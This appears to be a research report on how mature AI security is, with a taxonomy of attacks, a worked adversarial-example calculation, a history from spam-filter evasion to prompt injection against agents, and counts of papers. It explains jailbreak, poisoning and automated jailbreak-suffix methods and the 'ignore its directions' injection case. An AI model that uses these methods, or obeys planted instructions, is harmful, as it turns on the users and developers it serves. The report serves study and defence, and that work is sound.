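# How Mature Is AI Security Research? The Number of Researchers, the Age of the Literature and the Gap with Software Security

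## What attacking machine learning means, and how a field's maturity can be judged

AI security research is the study of how people can attack machine-learning systems and how developers can protect them. Developers build a machine-learning model by writing a training program, which adjusts a large set of numbers (the model's weights) until the model gives good answers on a collection of examples. These weights, rather than rules written by hand as in ordinary software, determine how the model treats new inputs. An attacker can interfere with the examples, the inputs or the weights.

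People often describe this field as immature. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI security* makes the typical claim that AI security is "very young", with core ideas still forming, and "a small field". The guide gives no starting date or head count, which is reasonable in careers advice but means that readers cannot check either claim. The field's age and size also depend on how it is defined. The guide focuses on preventing catastrophes and sets aside the many jobs in which people do conventional security work with AI tools. A field defined this way could be small even if a neighbouring field with nearly the same name is large.

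### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goal. Five kinds of attack recur.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In one well-known case, a vision system classified altered images of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attacker acts after training and does not modify the model.

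*Poisoning* is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what later users download. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Attackers can also extract information from a model. In *model extraction*, they send it carefully chosen queries and infer details of its architecture or weights from the answers. (Stealing the weights file from a developer's servers gets them further, but that is an ordinary break-in.) Queries can extract training data too. Language models memorise some passages word for word, and a prompt containing the start of one can make the model produce the rest, which sometimes includes a person's email address or telephone number.

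A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a language model give output its developer trained it not to give. An attacker might present the request as part of a role-play. They might also write it in Morse code or a less common language, which the model can process but its safety training may not have covered.

*Prompt injection* is text placed in material a language model reads, which the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, an assistant that summarises email may come across a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox. The weakness arises because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, and Vassilev and colleagues liken it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in programs that query databases. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the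 user, from a jailbreak, in which the user defies the model's designer. The NIST taxonomy uses "indirect prompt injection" for the outsider's attack and "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user, so anyone searching the literature has to allow for different terms.

### A worked example

The arithmetic behind an adversarial example is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. For example, a classifier might have 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness of 1,000 pixels, and weights of either 0.01 or -0.01. For one picture the total is +0.3, so the classifier answers "yes".

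An attacker may change each input by at most 0.05. She lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but all 1,000 changes together lower it by 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5. The score falls from +0.3 to −0.2, and the answer changes to "no".

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.0005 × √1,000, or 0.016. A tester who tried random noise for a long time would conclude that the classifier was very stable.

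In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule that the score can move by ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change allowed to any one input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The total effect grows with n while the limit on each change stays fixed. With 100 inputs instead of 1,000, the attack above would move the score by only 0.05 and fail. They also tried the attack on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that leaves the digits readable to a person.

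A neural network has no single weight for each input, so the attacker needs another way to find the worst direction. She uses the gradient, a list that gives, for each input, how fast the model's error rises as that input increases. Training relies on the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights; the attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the input. In the method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, she keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input by ε in that direction:

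change = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error, θ the weights, x the input and y the correct answer. One such step made a neural network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. That explanation is in doubt. *Explaining and Harnessing* assumed a roughly straight-line response near each input, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the response bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above is therefore exact for a linear classifier but only an intuition for a deep network, though the gradient method works for both.

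### Threat models and adaptive attacks

The example assumed that the attacker wanted any wrong answer, knew all the weights and could change each input by 0.05. These assumptions form a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can test a claim of security. An attacker with no limits could defeat any defence by swapping the picture for a different one.

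Researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and look at outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century. A system may depend on a secret key, which its owner can replace, but it should not depend on a secret design.

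The threat model also limits what counts as breaking a defence. If its designers promised protection only against changes below a certain size, a successful attack with larger changes is informative but does not refute their claim. Because threat models differ, percentages from different papers are often not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, illustrates this with two success rates that measure different risks, one for planting a backdoor that produces a chosen action and the other for degrading a robot's performance with a printed patch.

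Once the threat model is fixed, one common measure of robustness is the worst error an attacker can cause within the limits, averaged over many inputs:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x

Here f is the model and L is the size of its error. Testers can rarely compute the maximum, so they run attacks and report the worst result they find. If those attacks are weak, the reported result makes a weak defence look strong.

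This is why the *adaptive attack*, an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat, is so important. Some defences, for instance, distort the gradient so that the method described above no longer finds a useful direction, and existing attack programs fail. The harmful inputs still exist, however, and an attacker who understands the distortion can find them by querying the model or by computing the gradient of a different function. Nasr and colleagues add that the attacker should also spend considerable resources, in contrast to the common practice of testing language models on a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

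### How people handle a flaw in ordinary software

People who call AI security immature often compare it with software security, which has a settled routine for handling flaws, known as coordinated disclosure. Suppose a researcher finds that an overlong request to a web server lets a stranger run commands on it. She reports this privately to the maker, commonly with a deadline of about 90 days, after which she may publish the flaw even if there is no patch. The maker reproduces the fault, finds the lines of code responsible and writes a patch. The maker or another authorised body gives the flaw a number in the public register of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone who discusses it or scans for it is referring to the same flaw. The maker then publishes the patch with a notice, and administrators check which of their machines run the affected version and update them.

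The routine requires a mistake that somebody can find and fix. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts ordinary cyberattacks, which typically exploit bugs, with attacks on AI, which exploit weaknesses inherent in the algorithms. The linear classifier in the example has no faulty line of code to patch.

### Three fields that share a name

Counts of papers or people in "AI security" can refer to three different bodies of work.

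*Adversarial machine learning* is the academic study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Vassilev and colleagues limit it to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems, and leave attacks on their host computers to conventional cybersecurity. Some counts include only papers on adversarial examples, which Carlini (2018), in a reading list for newcomers, calls a "specific sub-field". Those counts leave out poisoning and extraction.

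*AI security* in the wide sense is the protection of AI systems against people who try to manipulate, steal or misuse them. This includes protecting model weights from theft, whether by a spy who reads signals leaking from a chip or an employee who copies files to a personal account. Some authors also include protection against the AI system itself. 80,000 Hours includes both this and the technical work of checking whether countries keep to agreements on AI. By that definition, an engineer who designs tamper-evident packaging for chips works in AI security, but may never appear in a count of papers on adversarial machine learning.

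In the *use of AI for hacking*, AI is the tool and the target is usually ordinary software. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), for example, discusses AI agents that run network scanners and programs that exploit flaws.

The word "offensive" causes much of the confusion. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024) and *Graph of Effort* (2025) both group attacks on AI with attacks that use it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses "offensive AI applications" only for systems that people use to attack something. A keyword search for "offensive AI" will therefore return both kinds of research. When the maturity of AI security is in question, *offensive machine learning* means research that attacks machine-learning systems. NIST avoided the word in a draft cybersecurity guide, open for comment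 until January 2026, and used separate headings for securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting attacks that use AI.

### Yardsticks of maturity

Researchers have no agreed test of whether a field is mature. For *Assessing the maturity of a research area* (2016), Keathley-Herring, Van Aken and colleagues searched three large collections of academic literature for one. They screened more than 23,000 results down to 123 papers that contained at least one criterion of maturity, only one of which defined maturity.

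They proposed their own definition, in which a mature field has a well-documented and accessible literature, a distinct community that agrees on it, and a clear difference from neighbouring fields. Its results hold up across methods and settings, other fields cite it, and practitioners use it. This definition is based on a framework of nine dimensions and 24 criteria, ranging from the number of authors to the existence of degree programmes.

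Keathley-Herring and colleagues judge each criterion separately, because a field can be advanced in one respect and backward in another. They tested the framework on engineering management, using 227 publications from one journal. They found a stable core of authors and established degree programmes, but the research relied heavily on case studies and literature reviews, and they wanted more statistical testing. They offered no formula for combining the criteria into one score.

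Their framework needs an addition to suit a security field. Its criteria for rigour include whether a paper states its research question and addresses validity. A paper on a new defence could meet all of them even if the defence fails against an attack designed to break it. This report therefore uses a separate yardstick for whether results hold up under attack, alongside six that follow the framework more closely.

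| Yardstick | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Dates of the first papers on each kind of attack | An old problem may have a new name |
| Volume | Papers per year, and the share that is recent | The result depends on the search terms |
| People | Distinct authors; staff in companies and institutes | One-time authors inflate the count; company staff may publish nothing |
| Balance of work | Shares of attacks, defences and other work | One paper may contain both an attack and a defence |
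| Lasting results | Defences that survive later adaptive attacks | A defence may stand only because nobody has tried to break it |
| Shared procedures | Common terms and tests; routines for reporting and fixing flaws | A procedure may exist on paper only |
| Use in practice | What companies know and do about attacks | Companies may keep incidents private |

Age and volume need separate rows because a field can be old even if many of its papers are recent. If the number of papers published each year doubles every two years, about half of all the papers will be less than two years old, whether the field began ten years ago or forty.

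## How old the field is: from spam filters in 2004 to AI agents

Academic research on attacking machine learning goes back to at least 2004 and began with spam filters. The filters of the time learned from examples which words were typical of spam, so spammers added harmless words to their messages and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. Whenever engineers adjusted the filters, spammers found new ways around them.

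### Evading spam filters, 2004 and 2005

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter used naive Bayes, a linear method that gives each word a weight:

weight of a word = log (how often it occurs in spam ÷ how often it occurs in legitimate mail)

The filter adds up the weights and blocks a message if the total passes a threshold. If "meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, its weight is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so a spammer can lower her total by adding the word. In the simplest version of the game, she gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost one point for each added word, so she would add up to 20 words, starting with those most typical of legitimate mail.

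Dalvi and colleagues tried this on a collection with 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of them unaltered and all 481 after the spammer added her words. They then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best move and looked for messages she could have disguised. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, but this relied on the generous assumption that each side knew the other's costs and methods. When they ran the game for many rounds, it never settled. The filter began to treat the added words as signs of spam, the spammer stopped using them, and a round later the filter no longer counted them as suspicious.

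Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer can see inside the filter. Their spammer can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. She takes one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter's decision changes. The last word she changed must matter to the filter. She then tests other words and looks for a way to get her spam through with as few changes as possible, undoing unnecessary changes and replacing two changes with one wherever the message still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that, for a linear filter that only registers whether each word is present, the final message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes.

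They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Depending on the filter and the spammer's word list, disguising a spam message took a median of 10 to 34 word changes. The method's weakness was the number of test messages it needed. The medians ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, and the worst case was nearly 6.5 million. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer never found a first word that changed the filter's classification. Still, this was a black-box attack in the modern sense, on filters trained on real users' mail, and one of its two inventors worked at Microsoft.

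Some attacks are older than these papers. In the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, the record of a workshop panel, the computer scientist Wenke Lee dates this kind of research to the early 2000s. His team fooled a system for detecting worms (programs that spread themselves between computers) by sending fake network traffic alongside the real attack to corrupt the data the system learned from. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) mention researchers who had already deceived fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. But they date the field to 2004 because they know of no earlier work that treats attacks on learning as a separate research problem.

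### A general theory and a name, 2006 to 2011

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, widened the question beyond spam. It classified attacks in three ways. The first is whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished system. The second is whether she cares about one particular input or accepts any mistake. The third is whether she wants harmful inputs to get through or wants so many errors that the owner switches the system off. NIST's 2025 taxonomy still uses the first and third.

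Barreno and colleagues also followed Kerckhoffs' principle, thirteen years before Carlini and colleagues urged people testing neural networks to follow it. The defences Barreno and colleagues proposed were much less developed. They suggested limiting a model's complexity, adding randomness and feeding the attacker false information, but called this part of their work speculative and left the testing to others.

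Experiments in poisoning followed, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reviews two of them. In the first, the attacker targets SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, by sending emails stuffed with thousands of ordinary words. Once trained on these emails, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks real mail, and a user who loses enough real mail will turn the filter off. In the second, the attacker targets a system that watches a network for unusual traffic. While the system is learning what is normal, the attacker adds extra traffic, a little more each week. Weekly growth of 5% or 15% made the system miss many more of the later attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took much longer to have this effect but was harder to notice.

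Huang and colleagues added the theft of private information to the earlier list of harms. Seven years after the first spam papers, they called adversarial machine learning "an emerging field of study".

By then the field had regular meetings. NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007. The AISec workshop, where Huang and colleagues presented their paper in 2011, started in 2008 and reached its 18th edition in 2025. A full conference followed only in 2023, when the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) began. SaTML, which covers privacy and fairness as well as security, held its fourth edition in Munich in March 2026.

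Biggio, Nelson and Laskov extended poisoning to a more sophisticated kind of model in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). They wrote that earlier researchers had poisoned only simple anomaly detectors, which leaves out the attack on SpamBayes. Ten years later, the paper won a Test of Time Award from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference (Biggio, *AI Security: Lessons Learned and Recent Advances*, 2022).

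### Two discoveries in 2013

The spam attacks had worked on linear classifiers, and early in 2013 some researchers still hoped that more complex models would be safe. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, two specialists in malicious PDF files, reported that their strongest attack on a nonlinear classifier succeeded with only 0.025% of the files, and they suggested that the classifier's complexity protected it. Biggio and Roli point out that Šrndić and Laskov had in effect designed their attack for linear classifiers.

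Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper on which Šrndić and Laskov were co-authors, built an attack suited to nonlinear classifiers. It solves the following problem:

minimise g(x′), subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

Here x is the malicious file, x′ the altered version, g the classifier's score for "malicious", d the amount of change and d_max the most change the attacker can make. The attacker follows the gradient of g downwards in small steps until the score stops falling. She tries to push the score as low as possible because, if the file barely passed, an engineer could catch it by moving the threshold slightly.

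The classifiers in this test counted keywords in the structure of a PDF. Removing a keyword can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first only because their score was almost flat in many places, which left the attacker without a direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that pulled the file towards the typical features of legitimate PDFs, and it worked far better. They also showed that an attacker without the real classifier can train a substitute on 100 files, a fifth of the number used for the original, and attack that instead with only slightly less success.

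A few months later, in December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at a similar attack from a different direction. They were not working on security. They wanted to understand what neural networks learn, and they expected that a tiny change to a picture would leave the network's answer alone. To test this they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give a chosen wrong label:

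minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = wrong label

They found such a change for every picture they tried, usually one too small to see. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Many of these pictures, which they called "adversarial examples", also fooled other models. In a test with handwritten digits, pictures made to fool one model caused error rates of between 2% and 87% in others, depending on the pair of models.

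Szegedy and colleagues' formula measures the smallest change to an input that will change a network's answer, which helps explain how the network works. Biggio and colleagues' formula measures how much damage an attacker can do when changes to the input are limited, which is what the owner of a malware detector needs to know. Biggio and Roli argue that researchers later confused the two and came to believe that an attack has to be invisible to count. A spammer can make visible changes to her message as long as it still sells the product.

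### Why so many accounts begin in 2013 or 2014

The discovery of adversarial examples in neural networks came just as those networks were becoming a very popular subject in computer science, and the name was memorable. Szegedy and colleagues had also tested linear classifiers, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that these have the same problem, but many readers took it for a new flaw specific to neural networks.

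Biggio and Roli call 2014 the "wrong start date" for the field and list methods that newcomers reinvented. In 2004, for example, Dalvi and colleagues improved a spam filter by training it against simulated attacks, the basic idea of what researchers now call adversarial training. Biggio and Roli have a stake in this argument, since Biggio's 2013 paper is among the neglected work. But anyone can check the dates of the older papers, and the strongest support for their argument comes from the other side of the dispute.

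By 2022, Nicholas Carlini's 2017 paper on testing neural networks was the sixth most cited ever to appear at a computer security conference. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) admits that the paper "makes it seem like the field of adversarial machine learning began in 2014". He had not read any of the earlier work. People used the paper as an introduction to the field, so they probably picked up the date along with the method. Carlini's 2018 reading list for newcomers goes back only to the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues. That is reasonable for a list on adversarial examples, but readers who stop there will not learn about the earlier work on spam filters.

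Carlini thinks that reading the older papers would not have changed his own work much, because the problems were different enough to need new methods. He is probably right about the methods, but the lesson from the PDF classifiers, that only an adaptive attack really tests a defence, would have carried over better. Researchers learned this again when many of the defences they proposed for neural networks failed.

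Security researchers were also slow to accept the subject. When Carlini submitted the paper to a European security conference in 2016, twelve years after the subject began, one reviewer told him that it was not about computer security and should go to a machine-learning conference. Others saw no clear reason to study the question.

### Language models and agents, 2022 to 2026

Language models follow instructions rather than choosing among labels as spam filters and image classifiers do, and this created a new kind of weakness. In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to translate into French a sentence that told it to ignore its directions and output a silly phrase instead, and the model did so. The next day the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". His *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) gave Goodside's examples, including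 a prompt that warned the model in advance about such tricks. Within the week, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) compared the problem to SQL injection.

People wrote most of the early attacks on language models by hand. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which automated the work for models trained to refuse harmful requests. Their program adds a string of characters to such a request. It uses the gradient to find replacements for parts of the string that should make the model more likely to begin its answer with agreement, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The finished strings often look like gibberish. The program developed them on openly available models, but some also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT.

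Both parts of this attack have precedents in the 2013 work on PDF files. An attacker cannot put half a word in a text or half a keyword in a PDF, so in both cases she uses the gradient to choose among whole replacements. She also prepares both attacks on a model she controls before using them on the target model, which she does not control.

The newest targets are agents, which are models that take actions as well as write text. A browser agent can read a web page and then click, type and send messages from the user's accounts, so an instruction hidden on the page can do real harm. OpenAI launched a browser with such an agent, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI had explained little in its launch announcement about how it was dealing with prompt injection. OpenAI's head of security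 then discussed the problem by name in a long public post, three years after it had appeared as a joke about a translation. By 2026 the research also covered robots, the subject of the survey *Physical AI*.

### Comparing the two timelines

Software security has a longer history. In 1972 James Anderson wrote a report for the US Air Force on how users could break into shared computers. One of its examples was a program that failed to check memory addresses, which let a user overwrite part of the operating system. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, still one of the main conferences, first met in 1980. In November 1988 the Morris worm, which exploited a fault closely related to the one in Anderson's example, spread to several thousand machines, a noticeable share of the internet at the time. The CVE list of known flaws opened in 1999. In early 2002 Microsoft stopped most new work on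 Windows for about two months while its programmers took security training and reviewed old code.

The counterparts in AI security are less exact. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist messages. Biggio and Roli count Tay as a real case of poisoning. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. In 2020 MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE list, joined Microsoft and others in publishing a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, now called ATLAS.

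| Milestone | Software security | Years from start | AI security | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early analysis of attacks | Anderson report, 1972 | 0 | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | 0 |
| Regular research meeting | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 1980 | 8 | AISec, 2008 | 4 |
| Widely reported incident | Morris worm, 1988 | 16 | Tay, 2016 | 12 |
| Shared register | CVE list, 1999 | 27 | ATLAS, 2020 | 16 |
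| Change in a large company's practice | Microsoft's security push, 2002 | 30 | Microsoft's AI red team, 2018 | 14 |

The table's dates show AI security moving faster at every step, but they overstate its progress because the paired events are not equivalent. The Morris worm disrupted computers across a whole network, while Tay was a single product. ATLAS describes types of attack and does not number individual flaws as the CVE list does. The 2002 push changed how thousands of programmers worked, whereas a red team tests what other people have built. AI security could also draw on the CVE list, the habit of reporting flaws privately and a generation of trained security researchers, all of which existed by 2004. In 2019, for instance, researchers built a copy of a commercial email filter from the scores it left in message headers and used the copy to find ways past the original. The flaw received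 an ordinary CVE number, 14 years after Lowd and Meek had shown how to probe a filter from outside.

Holding AI security to the standards of software security today is also unfair because AI security is 22 years old and software security is 54. In 1994, when software security was 22 years old, it had no CVE list, and Microsoft's security push was eight years away.

A more serious difficulty is that the technology under attack keeps changing. Software changed too, from mainframes to personal computers to the web, but much of what people had learned stayed useful. The fault that Anderson described in 1972 was recognisably the same kind that the Morris worm exploited 16 years later, and the remedy was still to check where a program writes in memory. But nobody could have studied prompt injection on a spam filter from 2004, because a spam filter does not follow instructions. Programmers prevent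 SQL injection, the closest older flaw, by sending a database its commands and its data separately, but they cannot do this with a language model, which has only one channel for both. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

The parts of the field differ widely in age, so a single starting date is misleading. Work on evading filters, probing a model from outside and poisoning its training data is about two decades old, as is the basic way of classifying attacks. Gradient attacks on neural networks date from 2013. Research on prompt injection, automated jailbreaks and attacks on agents built from language models is less than five years old and can fairly be called "very young", although it borrows many of its methods from the older work.

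## How many papers there are, and how recent they are

Counts of the papers on attacking and defending machine-learning models range from about 16,500 to about 33,000. The lower count includes only papers on adversarial examples posted on one website. The higher one covers all of adversarial machine learning, but only for the six years to the end of 2024. About half of the papers in the lower count are less than three and a half years old, so it is fair to call the literature recent. Most of the evidence suggests that it is not growing unusually fast.

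### Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples

Nicholas Carlini kept a list of every paper on adversarial examples that he could find on arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. On 26 November 2019, he put the number at "1000+". The list had 13,697 entries when the updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by the research group at Waseda University in Japan that now continues the list.

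A paper qualifies for the list if it is mainly about adversarial examples or uses them extensively. This rule excludes most work on poisoning and model stealing, but it includes papers that use adversarial examples for another purpose, such as hiding a face from a recognition system. The list also omits papers that appeared only in a journal or at a conference. Lorenz (2024), who keeps a list modelled on Carlini's, applies the same rule and warns that he cannot guarantee that his list is complete.

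At most 12,697 of the entries date from after November 2019, or about 180 a month over 70 months. The list grew nearly fourteenfold in that time, doubling about every 18 months. The true growth was probably a little slower, because the starting count of "1000+" is a minimum.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reached a similar number in *AutoAdvExBench* using a different method. They wanted a large collection of defences to test whether AI agents could break them, so they downloaded 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and ran a simple text filter over them. The filter kept just over 10,000 papers, about one in 60, that might concern adversarial examples.

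Carlini and his co-authors describe the 612,495 papers as almost everything posted to arXiv in those years, but this does not fit arXiv's figures. The site received 9,869 papers in September 2016 alone, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a notice on its blog. Ten years at that pace would bring nearly 1.2 million. Carlini and his co-authors probably downloaded only some subjects, such as computer science. If so, one in 60 is the share of papers on adversarial examples within those subjects, not within science as a whole. The check is also not fully independent, since Carlini worked on both counts.

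### The continuation by text classifier

Waseda University's group continues the list with a program that searches new arXiv papers each week for wording like that of the original 13,697. It works in two steps. The first, called TF-IDF, gives each word in a paper a number:

number for a word = how often it occurs in the paper × log (all papers ÷ papers that contain it)

The second factor is log 2, or about 0.7, for a word that occurs in half of all papers, and log 100, or about 4.6, for a word that occurs in one paper in a hundred. An unusual word such as "perturbation" therefore counts for much more than a common one such as "model".

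The second step, logistic regression, is a linear classifier like the spam filters of 2004. It learns its weights from the original list and converts the total s into a score between 0 and 100%:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The group includes every paper that scores at least 40%.

By 1 September 2026 the program had found 2,806 papers posted since 15 September 2025, or about 244 a month. The monthly totals from March to August were 248, 241, 341, 295, 220 and 226. The other 1,235 papers were posted in the five and a half months before March, at about 225 a month. Apart from a rise in May and June, the pace hardly changed during the year.

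The group tested the classifier on papers that it had not used in training and reports an AUC of 0.998. This means that, given one random paper on the topic and one off it, the classifier scores the first higher 998 times in 1,000. That is excellent, but AUC does not measure the share of papers on the list that belong there. Suppose that 200 of a month's 40,000 papers are on the topic, and the classifier accepts all of them along with 0.2% of the rest. It then wrongly accepts about 80 papers, so more than a quarter of the list is off the topic.

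This does happen, as the entries with low scores include a study of malicious links on social media, a paper on cheating in online games and one on checking the holograms in identity documents. The 40% threshold also affects the total. About a quarter of the entries for August 2026 score below 50%, so a threshold of 50% would have cut that month's count from 226 to about 171.

The classifier also scores some of the newest research too low, because it was trained on a list of papers on adversarial examples, and papers on prompt injection use different words. Several papers that are plainly about attacks on AI agents score only 41%, and similar papers have probably fallen just below the cutoff. The continuation therefore includes some papers from outside AI security and undercounts the fastest-growing part of the field.

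### The age of the papers

The original list and its continuation together contain 16,503 papers (13,697 + 2,806). Of these, 2,806, or 17%, are from the latest eleven and a half months. At least 1,000, or 6%, date from before the end of November 2019.

These few dates are enough to estimate the age of the median paper, the one with as many papers before it as after. The newer half of the 16,503 papers is about 8,250, of which 2,806 are from the latest year and about 5,450 are from before mid-September 2025. At the long-run average of just over 180 a month, those 5,450 would have taken 30 months, putting the median paper at about March 2023, nearly three and a half years before September 2026. More likely, the monthly number rose steadily up to 2025, in which case the median paper dates from about July 2023 and was a little over three years old.

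By the same reasoning, about a third of the papers are less than two years old, compared with about half in a field whose yearly output doubles every two years. The literature on adversarial examples is young, but its share of recent papers is no longer as high as in a field in its first years of rapid growth. The list grew by only 20% in the latest year, compared with an average of more than 50% a year between 2019 and 2025.

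Citation counts also date the start of the rapid growth to about the same time. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers cited in systematization papers, which are surveys that organise and assess existing work. Both kinds were rare until about 2015, and then their numbers rose. Surveys take time to write and publish, so they cite few recent papers, which is why the numbers seem to fall after 2022. Measuring the field's age from citations alone would therefore make it look older than it is.

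### The wider count from the Emerging Technology Observatory

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University sorts research articles by topic, and its latest update added adversarial machine learning as a separate topic. ETO counts an article towards a country if at least one author works at an organisation there, so an article with authors in two countries counts for both.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 |
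|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | 105% |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | 395% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | 23% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | 89% |

Dividing a country's article count by its share gives an estimate of the world total. The 8,984 articles that make up 27% give 8,984 ÷ 0.27 = 33,300, the American figures give 6,064 ÷ 0.18 = 33,700, and the Indian figures give 3,848 ÷ 0.12 = 32,100. These estimates differ because the percentages are rounded, and only a total between about 32,800 and 33,500 fits all three. The world total is therefore about 33,000 articles in six years, or 5,500 a year.

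That is twice the 16,503 papers on the two arXiv lists, even though the lists cover more years. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the lists contain at most about 12,000 papers, so ETO's count is nearly three times as large. This is partly because ETO's topic is wider than adversarial examples, and partly because ETO draws on a general collection of academic literature, which includes journals and conferences whose authors may never post on arXiv. ETO's classification may also admit some loosely related articles, which makes it hard to say how much each reason contributes.

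ETO's figures cover only articles in English, so the true Chinese total is higher. Some articles also lack information about where their authors work.

The growth rates reflect a shift between countries more than a worldwide boom. Assuming output changed by the same amount each year, China went from about 980 articles in 2019 to about 2,010 in 2024, while the United States fell from about 1,060 to about 960. American articles are still cited more on average (43 times, against 26 for Chinese articles), but China now has a larger share of the most-cited articles (32%, against 26% for the United States).

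The field may therefore seem to have stopped growing to an American researcher, but it would seem to be growing to one in India, where output rose almost fivefold.

### Growth compared with neighbouring fields

The same ETO figures, which cover the ten countries with the most articles, give a rough growth rate for the whole topic. If each country's output changed linearly, the ten together published about 3,160 articles in 2019 and 5,300 in 2024, an increase of just under 70%. This estimate counts internationally written articles more than once and ignores smaller countries, but it is good enough to compare with other fields. The other rows of the table below come from ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* and *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

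| Field | Years | English-language articles | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 2019–2024 | about 33,000 | about 70% (estimate) |
| Cybersecurity | 2017–2022 | about 210,000 | 57% |
| Self-driving and other autonomous systems | 2019–2024 | about 23,000 | 165% |
| AI in medicine | 2019–2024 | nearly 200,000 | 213% |
| Large language models | 2019–2024 | more than 130,000 | 886% |

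Adversarial machine learning has grown slightly faster than cybersecurity and much more slowly than the areas of AI in the table. The cybersecurity figures cover an earlier period, so the small difference between 70% and 57% is only weak evidence of faster growth. The gaps between adversarial machine learning and the areas of AI are too large for a difference in periods to explain.

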